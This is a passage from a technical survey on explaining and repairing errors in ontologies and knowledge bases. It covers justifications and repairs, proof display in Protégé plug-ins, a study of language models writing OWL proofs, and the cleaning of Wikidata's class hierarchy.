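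*Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows how to compute both without listing the justifications first. To find the intersection, a program removes each statement in turn, tests whether the conclusion still follows, and puts the statement back whatever the result. If the conclusion doesn't follow without a statement, that statement is in every justification. For Ana, the conclusion still follows in all seven tests, so the intersection is empty. To find the union, the program builds a tree much like Reiter's, but abandons a branch once every statement left on it is already in the union.

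The tests of these methods covered 95 ontologies, each with fewer than 10,000 statements, and more than 100,000 conclusions. Computing the intersection took 0.46 seconds on average, slightly longer than finding a single justification, though the slowest case took nearly six minutes. More than 85% of the conclusions had only one justification. The intersection was empty for 2.35% of the conclusions, and an engineer could remove any of the others by deleting one statement.

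Chen and colleagues call a repair optimal if it deletes as few statements as possible. The number of deleted statements is a poor measure of the damage a repair does. Deleting (e) or (f) would be an optimal repair of the amputation error, but it would also remove the correct conclusion that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. Both conclusions depend on those statements, and an engineer who looked only at the justification for the false one would not see that. Deleting (b) would preserve the conclusion about injuries, but SNOMED CT would then have no definition of an amputated hand.

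Listing repairs can also be infeasible, even when listing justifications is easy. If a conclusion has 20 justifications with two statements each and no shared statements, an engineer can read all 40 statements in a few minutes. But there are again 1,048,576 minimal repairs, because each repair removes one of the two statements from every justification. The 20-step chain, by contrast, has over a million justifications but only 80 minimal repairs, each of which blocks both routes at one step.

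### Keeping only the part of a statement that matters

A justification consists of whole statements, and a long statement may contain a good deal that the conclusion doesn't need. In 2008 Horridge, Parsia and Sattler proposed "laconic" justifications, which, as Peñaloza describes them, keep only the pieces that are actually responsible. The amputation error needs only this much:

```
AmputationOfFinger ⊑ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerS
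Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandS ⊑ AmputationOfHand
HandP   ⊑ HandS
FingerS ⊑ HandP
```

Statement (e) no longer includes its second half, that a hand part is part of an entire hand. An engineer who deleted all of (e) would have lost that fact unnecessarily. The definition in (b) now applies in only one direction, which makes the mistake easier to see. Under (b), any amputation at the hand *or at any part of it* is an amputation of the hand.

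The shorter version also suggests gentler repairs. Peñaloza reports on later work in which a program replaces a faulty statement with a weaker one, removing the unwanted conclusion while keeping as much of the rest as possible. At Ana's university, an engineer could limit rule 3 to people who got their passes from the security desk at the end of the safety course. The rule would still apply to researchers who got their passes that way, but no longer to cleaners.

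### Why the reasoner cannot choose the repair

When a conclusion is false, each of its justifications must contain at least one false statement, but logic alone can't show which. Each of Ana's ten repairs leaves five statements that could all be true of some university, so a reasoner can't determine which repair is correct for the actual one.

Preferring the smallest repair doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that errors are few. If rules 2 and 3 are both false, deleting 3 and 7 would remove the false conclusion about Ana but leave rule 2 in place, where it could cause other errors later.

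Rodler (2016) stresses in *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* that any two repairs leave knowledge bases with different conclusions, so picking one at random can lose conclusions that people wanted or keep ones they didn't. Reading all the repairs may not be realistic either. He cites a knowledge base of only 1,300 statements that had 1,782 minimal repairs.

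He proposes that the program ask a specialist questions, as OntoDebug did in one of the student trials, and use the answers to rule out repairs. Each question divides the candidates into those that fit only a "yes", those that fit only a "no" and those that fit either answer. For Ana, the program might start where Poole and Mackworth's procedure did, by asking whether she holds a pass to Lab 3:

- The two repairs that delete rule 3 fit only a "yes", because the statements they keep imply that she holds a pass.
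- The six that delete 1, 2 or 4 fit only a "no". If she does hold a pass, rule 3 still makes her trained.
- The two that delete 5 fit either answer. If Lab 3 isn't a laboratory, none of the three rules about laboratories applies to it.

Ana holds a pass, which leaves four of the ten repairs. Confirming that Lab 3 is a laboratory leaves two, and confirming that Ana is a fire warden leaves one. That repair deletes 3 and 7. A wrong answer to any of the three questions would lead the program to the wrong repair.

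In SNOMED CT, the corresponding question is whether someone who has lost a finger has lost a hand. The reasoner could not have answered it from the definitions. Those for amputations, (a) and (b), have exactly the same form as those for injuries, (c) and (d), and the reasoner treats the names "Amputation" and "Injury" only as symbols.

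## Protégé: showing an engineer a proof that can be followed

An engineer can know exactly which statements led to a false conclusion and still not see how it follows from them. Several research groups have worked on this problem in Protégé, the most widely used ontology editor. Mark Musen built the first version in 1987, and a team at Stanford University still develops it as free software.

Protégé displays an ontology's classes as a tree, which engineers can expand branch by branch, and a search box finds a class by name. Selecting a class shows its notes and its broader classes, both those that someone entered and those that the reasoner inferred, as described in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022). Clicking the "?" button beside an inferred entry opens a window that explains it. Since 2008 Protégé has been able to list justifications,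 the smallest sets of statements from which a conclusion follows. *Evonne* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2022) calls this very useful for large ontologies, but adds that it is often not obvious why a conclusion follows from its justification.

### Five statements about films

Horridge and colleagues studied a film ontology from which it follows that no person can exist. The justification has five statements, which in plain English are roughly these:

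1. Nothing is both a person and a film.
2. Everything R-rated is a categorised film.
3. Every categorised film is a film.
4. Something is R-rated if it has a thriller script or if all its violence ratings are high, and only then.
5. Anything that has a violence rating is a film.

Statement 4 may be a poor account of how films get their ratings, but none of the five statements seems relevant to whether people exist.

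Any object, such as a teapot, is a film by statement 5 if it has a violence rating. If it has none, then all its violence ratings are high, because it has no rating that isn't high. By statement 4 it is R-rated, so by statements 2 and 3 it is a film. The same argument works for everything, including people, but by statement 1 no person is a film.

People miss the step where a condition on *all* of a thing's violence ratings holds because the thing has none. In CLASSIC, a condition on all of a person's children likewise held if the person was childless. In everyday English, "all its violence ratings are high" suggests there is at least one, and whoever wrote statement 4 probably meant that. Adding "and it has at least one" would fix the statement.

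Ana's safety training also followed from five statements, but anyone who knows the laboratory can follow the reasoning. The length of a justification is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. Deleting statements to see what changes wouldn't help much with the films either, since removing any one of the five undoes the conclusion that people can't exist.

### Which justifications people understand

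The experiments on this are small. Rodler and colleagues review three of them:

- Twelve students debugged ontologies in an editor called Swoop. All had at least nine months' experience and half an hour of extra training. The results suggested that they needed justifications to find the faults, but the group was too small for statistical significance.
- Fourteen undergraduates tried to understand justifications, which turned out to fall into easy ones and hard ones. There were too few students to establish what made the hard ones hard.
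- Fourteen software engineers repaired an ontology about hydrology, a subject they knew nothing about. Six had a tool based on justifications, and eight looked for patterns that often indicate a mistake. Both groups took about the same time. The patterns led to more accurate repairs, although the other tool offered no help with repairs at the time.

Rodler and colleagues also tested how well people understand single statements. They gave 29 students ten statements each. Every statement came with three possible translations between the formal language and English, and the students rated their confidence in each translation. On a scale from 0 to 1, their confidence in the right translation averaged 0.95 for patterns that two experts had classed as easy and 0.55 for hard ones. Nested expressions and negation caused most of the trouble, especially the negation of a compound expression.

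They used these answers to build a scoring rule, on which 1 is easiest. "Every X is a Y" scores 1. "No X has a part that is a Z" scores 0.25, and the equivalent "all of an X's parts are non-Zs" scores 0.29. They tested the rule on 23 other students, who each judged 25 statements true or false. The scores correlated at 0.36 with the share of correct answers and at −0.70 with how difficult the students found the questions. The rule therefore predicted what felt hard better than it predicted mistakes. This is a limitation, because someone could find the film statement easy and still be misled by it.

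### Filling in the missing steps

A proof starts from the same statements as a justification and adds intermediate conclusions, each of which must follow from the ones before it. For the films, it could look like this:

| | Conclusion | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Everything R-rated is a film | 2 and 3 |
| b | Anything whose violence ratings are all high is a film | a and 4 |
| c | Anything with no violence rating is a film | b |
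| d | Everything is a film | c and 5 |
| e | Nothing is a person | d and 1 |

An engineer reading down the table will probably object to step c, since a teapot has no violence rating and isn't a film. Step c follows from b alone, and b follows from a and statement 4. Step a is harmless, so the error is in statement 4. The engineer can find it this way without already knowing the rule about empty conditions.

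Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*, point out that a justification can itself count as a proof, one that jumps from the stored statements to the conclusion in a single step. Sometimes that is the best explanation. Researchers therefore need ways to compare proofs of the same conclusion, and they mostly use three:

- Size is the number of statements in the proof, counting the stored ones, the intermediate ones and the conclusion. It matters to someone who has to read everything.
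- Depth is the number of steps on the longest path from a stored statement to the conclusion. It matters to someone who follows only the most suspicious branch.
- Step difficulty estimates how hard each step is to see, from features such as nesting and the variety of logical operators. A step also scores as harder if it depends on a class turning out to contain everything or nothing, as the class of films does here.

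The proof in the table has size 10 and depth 5. The bare justification, treated as one step, has size 6 and depth 1, so it is smaller and shallower but much harder to follow. A program that looked only for small or shallow proofs could therefore show an engineer the bare justification, which was the original problem.

Finding the smallest proof can also be slow. If a proof may derive a conclusion once and reuse it, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is much easier if the proof has to be a tree, in which each use of a conclusion gets its own derivation. A program can then give each stored statement a size of 1, and each derived statement a size of 1 plus the sizes of the statements it follows from. It settles these sizes from smallest to largest until it reaches the conclusion in question. This doesn't work with reuse, because how much a branch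 adds to the proof's size depends on what the other branches already contain.

*Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2021) shows that a similar method also finds the shallowest proof quickly in a simple logic like EL, where the number of possible steps stays manageable. In richer logics that number can grow exponentially, and the search may take exponential time.

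### What Evee and Evonne display

Evee is a set of Protégé plug-ins that add such proofs to the explanation window. An engineer chooses a type of proof from a menu, and Evee shows the conclusion with a triangle beside it. Clicking the triangle reveals the statements the conclusion follows from, each with its own triangle. The engineer can cancel a long search and see the best proof found so far, with a warning that a better one may exist.

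For ontologies in EL, Evee takes its steps from a reasoner called ELK. EL has no way to express "all its ratings are high", so ELK could not produce the film proof. For richer logics, Evee can build what its developers call elimination proofs:

1. It finds a justification.
2. It picks a name that doesn't occur in the conclusion, such as "categorised film".
3. It replaces the statements that use this name with new ones that don't, keeping everything else that follows from them. This operation is known as forgetting.
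4. It repeats this until only the names in the conclusion are left.

Forgetting terms in sequence can produce the film proof. Forgetting "categorised film" gives step a, and forgetting "R-rated" gives step b. Forgetting "high" gives step c, the one people miss, because "anything with no violence rating is a film" is all that b implies without mentioning high ratings. Forgetting "violence rating" and "film" gives the last two steps.

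Evee can also produce more detailed proofs by recording each inference that the forgetting program makes. The developers compared these with elimination proofs on 327 conclusions from biomedical ontologies. The detailed proofs were 90% larger on average, and their steps were 10% easier by the difficulty measure. But the hardest step in a detailed proof scored 29% higher, which the developers take as a sign that elimination proofs can hide difficult reasoning. The program also failed to finish 24 of the detailed proofs and two of the elimination proofs within five minutes.

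Evonne is a separate web application with more ways to display a proof. It can draw the proof as a tree or as a vertical list with the connections at the side. A third layout initially shows only the justification and the conclusion, joined by a single node, and the engineer can pull individual steps out of that node from either end. A small map shows which part of a large proof is on the screen, and a second window shows how the statements relate to the rest of the ontology.

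Engineers can also give Evonne a list of terms they know, and it hides the proof of any statement that uses only those terms. Its developers tested this on 2,000 conclusions from SNOMED CT, using vocabularies made for purposes such as general practice. The proof got shorter in 770 cases. In 91 of these, only the conclusion remained. In the other 679, the shortened proofs averaged 68% to 93% of their original length, depending on the vocabulary.

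Hiding familiar terms is safe only if the ontology is right about them. An engineer who listed "person" as a known term would see none of the film proof, because its conclusion mentions no other class. CLASSIC's pruning carried the same risk. Evonne's developers wrote in 2022 that they still needed to evaluate it with potential users.

### One conclusion, three kinds of proof

The shape of a proof also depends on which steps the reasoner allows. Suppose eight statements form a chain: every A is a B, every B is a C, and so on. A reasoner can start at one end and add one statement at a time, which takes seven steps. Or it can join neighbouring pairs and then join the results, which gives a proof with a depth of three. Both proofs contain 15 statements, but they differ in cutwidth, which estimates how many statements someone reading from top to bottom has to keep in mind at once. The long proof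 scores 2 and the compact one scores 4.

In *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025), Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues compared three sets of inference rules for logics in the EL family on 1,573 conclusions. ELK's rules extend a conclusion with stored statements, as in the thin proof. The second set, from a standard textbook, can combine any two results, as in the compact proof. The third set, Envelope, comes from an early paper on EL and gave proofs with much the same shape as ELK's.

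The textbook proofs were shallower than the other two kinds in 1,503 cases. ELK's proofs were smaller than the textbook proofs in 584 cases and had easier steps on average in 1,062. ELK's proofs were smaller than Envelope's in 1,025 cases and had easier steps in 1,281. Alrabbaa and colleagues find that no kind is best overall, but consider ELK's proofs better for most explanations. Shallow proofs suit displays where scrolling is awkward.

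Their software produced only one proof per conclusion for each set of rules and seemed to favour shallow ones, which may exaggerate the differences. Earlier user studies give the difficulty score some support, but in this comparison they didn't ask anyone to read the proofs, so they did not test whether an engineer finds a mistake sooner with a thin proof or a compact one.

### When the reasoner has rewritten the rules

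A proof can be easy to follow and still refer to rules that nobody wrote. To save time, many reasoners replace an engineer's rules with others that lead to the same conclusions. Ivliev, Krötzsch and Marx (2026), in *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies*, show what goes wrong with a small example, which here is about routes between places:

```
Original:   route(x, y) ← link(x, y)
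            route(x, y) ← route(x, z), route(z, y)

Rewritten:  route(x, y) ← link(x, y)
            route(x, y) ← route(x, z), link(z, y)
```

The original rules join two routes that meet into a longer one, while the rewritten rules extend a route one link at a time. Both find the same routes. Given links from a to b, b to c and c to d, the rewritten rules start with the route from a to b, then extend it to c and then to d. An engineer who doubts the last step will look in the ontology for a rule that adds a link to a route and not find one.

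Ivliev and colleagues repair this with templates. For each rewritten rule, a program works out in advance how to derive the same result from the original rules. Here the template for "add a link" has two steps: the link from c to d is itself a route, and two routes that meet make a longer one. The program then replaces each step in the proof that uses a rewritten rule with that rule's template.

To find out whether templates exist, the program treats the conditions of each rewritten rule as facts and checks whether the original rules lead to its conclusion. If they do for every rewritten rule, templates are enough. Templates would not be enough if the engineer had written the link-by-link version and the reasoner had changed it to one that joins whole routes. The link-by-link rules can't join two routes that meet without the individual links inside the second route. The program then has to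 rearrange the whole proof, collecting the links from left to right and adding them one by one. Ivliev and colleagues describe such rearrangements in a more powerful logical language, which can refer to the whole proof tree.

A simpler method that always works is to run the original rules on only the facts at the bottom of the rewritten proof. This takes polynomial time, and Ivliev and colleagues prove that for some rules no method is essentially easier, at least when the proof is stored compactly.

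The recovered proof may be far larger than the one the reasoner found. In one example, each step under the original rules uses the previous result twice, so a proof drawn as a tree doubles in size with every step. After ten steps, it would repeat its starting fact 1,024 times. The program therefore stores each result once, and several steps can refer to it.

### Asking questions instead

Query-based debugging, which used answers to a program's questions to narrow Ana's ten possible repairs to one, doesn't require the engineer to follow a proof. In OntoDebug, the Protégé plug-in from the student trials, the user marks each statement with a green plus or a red minus, or leaves it blank. For a teaching ontology about koalas, the statements include "every koala with a PhD is a koala" and "every koala with a PhD is a person".

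For the films, a good question would be whether everything without a violence rating should be R-rated. Anyone would answer no, and that answer is enough to identify statement 4 as the fault, because statement 4 implies yes on its own. If the question is instead whether everything whose violence ratings are all high should be R-rated, an engineer who overlooks that this includes things with no violence rating may well answer yes. The program would then treat statement 4 as correct and look for the fault in the other four.

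The choice of question therefore matters, and so does the time it takes to find one. In *Towards Better Response Times and Higher-Quality Queries in Interactive Knowledge Base Debugging*, Rodler (2018) criticises earlier programs for generating many candidate questions and calling the reasoner to check each one while the user waits. His method first sets how the question should divide the possible repairs, then looks for the question that makes this division with the fewest or most understandable statements. Neither step needs the reasoner, but an optional last stage uses it to find simpler wording.

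In the second 2019 trial by Rodler and colleagues, the students worked faster when the program chose the questions. They started with more than 1,000 possible repairs. Halving 1,000 repairs with each yes-or-no answer would take about ten questions, and the students needed 11.6 on average. When they wrote their own tests, they needed 13.1 tests. Answering a question took about a minute and a half, compared with two minutes and twenty seconds to write a test.

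The questions made little difference to accuracy. Of the 23 students, 17 found every fault with the questions and 16 did without them. Average confidence was above 90% either way. Every student who answered questions kept answering until only one repair was left, although the list of remaining repairs stayed on the screen. This is sensible if all the answers are right, but some were wrong. Three of the five faults planted in one ontology for the first trial were statements with "only", such as "a library offers only visits", which also hold for a library that offers nothing.

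### Language models as proof writers

A language model could in principle write the explanation itself. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, tested this on 350 conclusions from SNOMED CT and 70 each from a food ontology and a gene ontology. They mixed the statements of a justification with an equal number of irrelevant ones on similar subjects, and gave each model three tasks:

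1. Pick out the statements that the conclusion needs.
2. Cut each one down to the part that matters.
3. Derive the conclusion step by step.

A program checked the simplified statements and every step of the derivation. These are some of the results for SNOMED CT when the prompt included a short list of inference rules:

| Model | Answers in the required format | Match with the right statements | All simplifications correct | Whole derivation correct |
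|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini | 83% | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 96% | 69% | 72% |
| Magistral-Small | 34% | 85% | 39% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 87% | 67% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 40% | 6% | 7% |

The last three columns cover only answers in the required format. If the others count as failures, GPT-o4-mini produced a correct derivation for about 78% of the conclusions and Qwen3-32B for about 53%. Both did well on simple chains, even long ones, but worse when the proof had to combine statements about relations, such as "every A affects some B". These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

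Irrelevant statements were a bigger problem than formal notation. With 20 irrelevant statements for every relevant one, and without the list of rules, GPT-o4-mini's overall success at derivation fell from 74% to 35%. Real ontologies such as SNOMED CT are far noisier. It would make more sense to let an ordinary reasoner find the justification and use the model only to explain it.

Yang and colleagues also removed up to four necessary statements from some of the examples. GPT-o4-mini was good at detecting that something was missing, scoring about 0.93 out of 1. It was less good at identifying the relevant statements that remained, and got worse as more were removed.

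For that test, the researchers translated the statements into English. In a separate comparison, GPT-o4-mini's performance at picking out statements fell by less than 8% when they were in English. But the researchers could not check the model's simplifications and derivations in English automatically, because their program could verify steps only in formal notation. An engineer who wants a plain English explanation could ask the model for both an English and a formal version and have a reasoner check the formal one, but would still have to check that the English matched it.

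## Wikidata: inspecting a knowledge base edited by volunteers

Protégé's proofs explain a reasoner's conclusions, but Wikidata, the free knowledge base that supplies many of the facts on Wikipedia, has no general reasoner. Its users draw conclusions themselves, using queries and their own programs, from statements that almost anyone can edit.

Wikidata opened in October 2012 and had more than 123 million entries by October 2026. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology, lists 25,203 recent contributors for May 2025, or nearly 5,000 entries for each. People can edit Wikidata without the kind of training given to the staff who browsed and corrected Cyc.

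Most entries are items, each with an identifier, a label, a short description and a list of statements. The item for the writer Douglas Adams, Q42, includes the statement that his father was Christopher Douglas Adams. Two relations organise the items into classes. "Instance of" links a thing to its class. *Instances and Classes*, in the Wikidata Query Service tutorial, gives the example of the first *Star Wars* film, which is an instance of "film". "Subclass of" links a class to a broader one, so every instance of the narrower class is also an instance of the broader one.

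Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024), in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, explain that Wikidata does not work out what follows from these links. Douglas Adams is an instance of "human", and "human" is a subclass of "person", but a query for direct instances of "person" will miss him. The person writing the query has to include the inference:

```
?x wdt:P31/wdt:P279* wd:Q215627
```

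P31 is "instance of", P279 is "subclass of" and Q215627 is "person". The asterisk allows any number of subclass links, including none. The query is written in SPARQL, the language that Wikidata's query service uses.

### How a film became a condition

Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026), in *WiCleanData*, found that on 9 May 2026 the class "film" fell under the very general class "condition". A query for conditions, like the one above, would therefore have included *Star Wars*. The chain went from "film" to "video work", then to "video recording", and through further classes to "condition".

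An editor who noticed this could ask for every link on any chain between the two classes. In plain notation, the query is:

```
film     subclass of*   ?lower
?lower   subclass of    ?upper
?upper   subclass of*   condition
```

Each chain from "film" to "condition" is a justification, and if no links form a loop, the query returns the union of all the chains. Reading the union is much more practical than reading the chains one at a time, since Peng and colleagues count an average of 75 paths from a class to the top of the hierarchy.

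The editor could then go through the results as follows:

1. For each link, read the two descriptions and ask whether every member of the lower class belongs to the upper one.
2. "Film" to "video work" passes, because a film is a "work with a video component".
3. "Video work" to "video recording" fails. Wikidata describes video recording as a technique for recording, copying and broadcasting moving images, and a work is not a technique.
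4. Check which other classes fall under "video work", since removing the link will affect them too.
5. Remove the link and run the query again. If it still returns anything, another chain leads to the same conclusion.

As with Ana's training, each link could look right when read on its own. In everyday English a video recording is something you can watch, so an editor who read only the labels would probably accept the link. Another editor might reasonably keep it, change the description of "video recording" to match, and look for the mistake further up.

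### What each tool can reveal

An item's page shows the statements that people or programs have entered about it, with any references they gave. Its history shows who made each change and when. An editor can use the history of "video work" to find whoever added the bad link and ask about it. But the page for "film" lists only the classes directly above it. "Every film is a condition" has no reference or history because it is inferred rather than entered.

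The query service can search for a pattern across millions of items, but only if someone thinks of the pattern. Many complex queries run out of time because its database software, Blazegraph, is slow. Patel-Schneider and Doğan used a faster program, QLever, though in 2024 it worked on a copy of the data that was up to a week old. In June 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation and its German chapter, Wikimedia Deutschland, chose QLever to replace Blazegraph, and they plan to finish the move by the end of June 2027. An empty result may not mean that Wikidata has no matching items, because scholarly articles are now in a separate graph, which an editor has to query as well. These articles make up about a third of all items, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper for Wikimedia volunteers.

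Class-tree viewers draw the links above a class, so the editor doesn't have to open each page in turn. Peng and colleagues offer one that compares Wikidata's hierarchy with their cleaned version. These viewers make an odd ancestor such as "condition" easy to notice, but the editor still has to judge which link below it is wrong.

Constraint reports are based on rules about how to use a property. *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* (Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "place of birth", whose value must be a location. The footballer Lionel Messi was born in Rosario, Rosario is an instance of "big city", and subclass links lead from there to "geographic location", so the statement satisfies the rule. Wikidata treats these rules as hints and will store a statement that breaks one, whereas CLASSIC rejected anything that caused a contradiction.

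A violation may mean that the rule is wrong. Wikidata flagged the statement that Max, an animal actor, has *The Mask* as a notable work, because the rule for "notable work" did not allow individual animals. The check can also miss real errors. A statement passes if at least one chain connects the item to an allowed class, so an extra subclass link can make a bad statement pass but cannot make a good one fail. While "film" was classed under "condition", a property reserved for conditions would have accepted *Star Wars* without a warning.

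Editors mostly find violations in lists compiled by KrBot, a program that one volunteer runs. Developers on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia projects' task tracker, say they declined an earlier request to take over the program because its source code wasn't available. A request on the tracker for a searchable list of every violation, *List of all constraint violations*, is still open.

### Classes that should share no members

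A check could have caught the film error if someone had declared, for example, that no work is a condition. Wikidata has some declarations like this, which state that two classes are disjoint, meaning they can't share any members. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) examines how often Wikidata's contents break them.

An editor can declare two classes disjoint only by naming a third class and listing the separate classes that make it up. For example, "game" consists of games of chance, games of skill and games that combine the two. In the summer of 2024 Wikidata had 758 such declarations, which made 7,027 pairs of classes disjoint. A disjoint pair near the top of the hierarchy affects many others. "Abstract entity" had about 1.3 million subclasses and "concrete object" about 2.8 million, and no class in one group should share a member with any class in the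 other.

Only 51 of the 7,027 pairs had a subclass in common, but those pairs produced 86,042 violations by classes and nearly 10 million by individual items. (The study counts an item again for each pair it violates.) Doğan and Patel-Schneider describe several ways this happens:

- An editor confuses two related things. Someone had made "linguistic rights activist" a kind of social movement as well as a kind of person.
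- A label has two meanings. "Food waste" can be the food or the act of wasting it, so one class ended up under both concrete object and abstract entity.
- A general statement has exceptions. "Lake" was under "natural object", but "artificial lake" is under both "lake" and "artificial object".
- The declaration is wrong. Wikidata divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, which leaves no place for a seaplane.

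Nobody could examine 10 million violations by hand. Most of them are consequences of others, as with the impossible classes in the Tambis ontology. Doğan and Patel-Schneider used queries to find the highest class in each group, which they call the culprit:

1. Take a pair of disjoint classes, such as "gun" and "draft weapon".
2. Find every class that falls under both. These included "bow" and its 26 subclasses.
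3. Discard any class with a direct superclass that also falls under both.
4. Keep what is left. Here "bow" remains, and repairing it will very probably repair the 26 classes below it.

This reduced the total to 14,480 culprits, each causing nearly 700 violations on average. Of these, 13,520 came from one pair, "abstract entity" and "concrete object".

The mistake may not be in the culprit itself. Many culprits were kinds of gene. A gene can mean a sequence of bases, which is information, or a molecule in a cell. Editors had put "gene" under abstract entity, and had also put thousands of its subclasses under concrete object. The query did not pick out "gene" because it was under only one of these. Doğan and Patel-Schneider noticed that many culprits shared this superclass, and calculated that removing the links that make "gene" abstract would clear 10,656 culprits, 74% of the total. They had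 not yet made the change when they published, because it would have interfered with the rest of their investigation.

They had already repaired "biological sequence", which had the same double meaning and by itself caused about 50,000 class violations. There they kept the abstract meaning instead, citing an ontology from BioPortal, a biomedical collection. Both decisions are defensible, but they could not have made either from the queries alone, because deleting the other link would also have removed the contradiction.

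### Scoring and cleaning the hierarchy

Two later projects looked for errors that break no declared rule. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, first applied a strict test, under which nothing may be both an instance of an ordinary class and a subclass of one. They drew five samples of 100 items from each of six fields. In most fields at least 40% of the items failed, and in areas such as genetics and geography between 80% and nearly 100% did. The test also counts harmless redundant links, so these percentages are not error rates, and Zhao and Takeda consider it impractical to treat every failure as a mistake.

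They therefore developed scores to help editors decide where to look. One of them compares an item's text with that of the classes directly above it, using a language model that turns text into vectors:

score = (1 − cos(e, p)) × log(n + 1)

Here e is the vector for the item, p is the average vector for its classes, and n is the number of classes. The score rises as the texts become less alike, and a score of 0.6 or above counts as suspicious. An enzyme with three closely related classes scored 0.196. Nishi-Wakamatsu Station in Japan, which had ten classes including "junction station" and "human settlement", scored 1.482.

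The station is not a settlement, so the warning was useful, but the score doesn't identify which of the ten classes is wrong. It also penalises items for having many classes. With natural logarithms, an item with two classes reaches the threshold at a difference of about 0.55, while one with ten reaches it at 0.25. Zhao and Takeda built an interface where editors can look up an item's links and several such measures. They left it to future work to have people check whether the flagged items are wrong.

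Peng and colleagues went further and had language models make the repairs, in a separate copy of Wikidata. For each link from class A to class B, they asked three models whether A is a subclass of B and whether B is a subclass of A, and used the majority verdict:

| Is A a subclass of B? | Is B a subclass of A? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Keeps the link |
| Yes | Yes | Merges the classes |
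| No | Yes | Treats the link as reversed, and cuts it or merges the classes |
| No | No | Cuts the link, unless that would detach too many classes |

The models rejected the link from "video work" to "video recording", and a film is no longer classified as a condition in the copy. The whole process reduced 4.2 million classes to 35,000, partly by dropping classes that had no instances.

But the models evaluated each link separately. They accepted "book" as a subclass of "communications media", which is reasonable, yet further links put "book" under "state", which Peng and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. This is the same kind of error as the one about films, and it remained after the cleaning.

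The program rewrote the type rules and then left out the 7% of statements that still broke them, so every statement in the copy satisfies the rules. Some of the omitted statements may have been true. Peng and colleagues tested the copy on tasks such as classifying items and comparing documents, and it mostly did about as well as Wikidata or better. They don't report having people check a sample of the deleted links.

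### What browsing achieves without explanations

For chains of subclass links, a query can provide much of what an explanation facility would. The query about films returns the statements that support the conclusion, and the item histories show where each statement came from. Anyone can look these up and then correct the error immediately, which no outsider could do with Cyc.

The editor has to know SPARQL, though, and must already suspect that the conclusion is wrong. Each kind of inference also needs its own query. The query for films would not have found the sources of error among the genes, for which Doğan and Patel-Schneider wrote a separate program.

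Browsing Wikidata is less helpful when the conclusion appears in other software. *Enriching Taxonomies Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that used Wikidata's "instance of" statements to check classes proposed by a language model, and encountered many incorrect statements. A person who sees a strange result in such a tool would first have to find out which statements it had used. Wikidata has no record of this because the inference took place outside Wikidata.

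### Whether repairs keep up

Some errors can be fixed quickly once someone looks for them. Patel-Schneider and Doğan found 120 items, several of them people, that were instances of themselves, directly or through other links. They judged 113 to be mistakes, broke all 113 loops in July 2024, and made some further corrections. Afterwards, the number of classes at the top of an impossibly long chain of instances fell from 1,413 to 722. Another repair, meant to settle conflicts among more than 3,000 chemistry classes, had little visible effect, and the number of such conflicts rose from 3,159 to 3,446.

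Ferranti and colleagues give the broadest picture. They compared violations of 13 types of constraint in copies of Wikidata from 2019 and 2023. These are five of them:

| Constraint | Violations in 2019 | Of those, gone by 2023 | Violations in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject must belong to a given class | 3.1 million | 2.6 million | 34.3 million |
| The value must belong to a given class | 636,000 | 517,000 | 27.6 million |
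| The relation must hold in both directions | 3.7 million | 3.7 million | 253,000 |
| Two statements must not occur together | 175,000 | 117,000 | 1.8 million |
| There must be only one value | 2.8 million | 675,000 | 95 million |

Across all 13 types, about 65% of the violations from 2019 were gone by 2023, but the total had risen from roughly 21 million to 193 million. Almost half of the new total comes from the rule that allows only one value. The query for that rule counts ordered pairs of values, so an item with ten values adds 90 violations. Without this rule's violations, the total still rose more than fivefold.

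Some of the increase came from stricter rules and a larger knowledge base, not from worse editing. For two properties that hold web addresses, a new requirement to state the page's language led to more than 1.8 million violations, although the addresses may all have been correct.

A violation can also disappear without anyone correcting a fact. For statements that must not occur together, 74% of the repairs involved deleting the constraint. For the rule about the subject's class, at most 16% involved removing the statement or adding a class to the item. Editors more often changed which classes the rule allowed, and 35% of the repairs involved new subclass links. Many of those links were probably right, but a wrong one would also have cleared the warning, and the type check could not have detected it afterwards.

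Peng and colleagues put the number of type violations in 2026 at about 6 million, far below the 62 million that Ferranti and colleagues' figures give for 2023. They don't explain the difference, so it may not reflect progress. In 2026, Wikimedia Deutschland began work on a regular measure of how many violations break mandatory constraints. When the analyst described the method, the task, Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Analytics] [Request] [WDQM] Consistency of Wikidata's Data*, had data only from May 2026, and the analyst's account could check at most 25,000 items at a time.

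## Whether explanations make a knowledge-based system trustworthy

A Wikidata editor with the right query can see every link that makes *Star Wars* a condition, but still has to decide which links to believe. Seeing how a system reached a conclusion is only part of deciding whether to trust it. There are three separate questions:

1. Does the conclusion follow from the statements?
2. Are the statements true?
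3. Do people rely on the system when it is right, and overrule it when it is wrong?

For Ana's safety training, the answer to the first question is yes and to the second is no. The answer to the third depends on the safety officer. An officer who knows how cleaners get their passes will probably overrule the system, but a newly hired one may let Ana work among the chemicals.

### What each tool can answer

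The tools in the table below help with the first two questions. A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a finished proof against a fixed list of inference rules. It doesn't have to find the proof, so it can be much simpler than a reasoner.

| Tool | Does the conclusion follow? | Are the statements true? |
|---|---|---|
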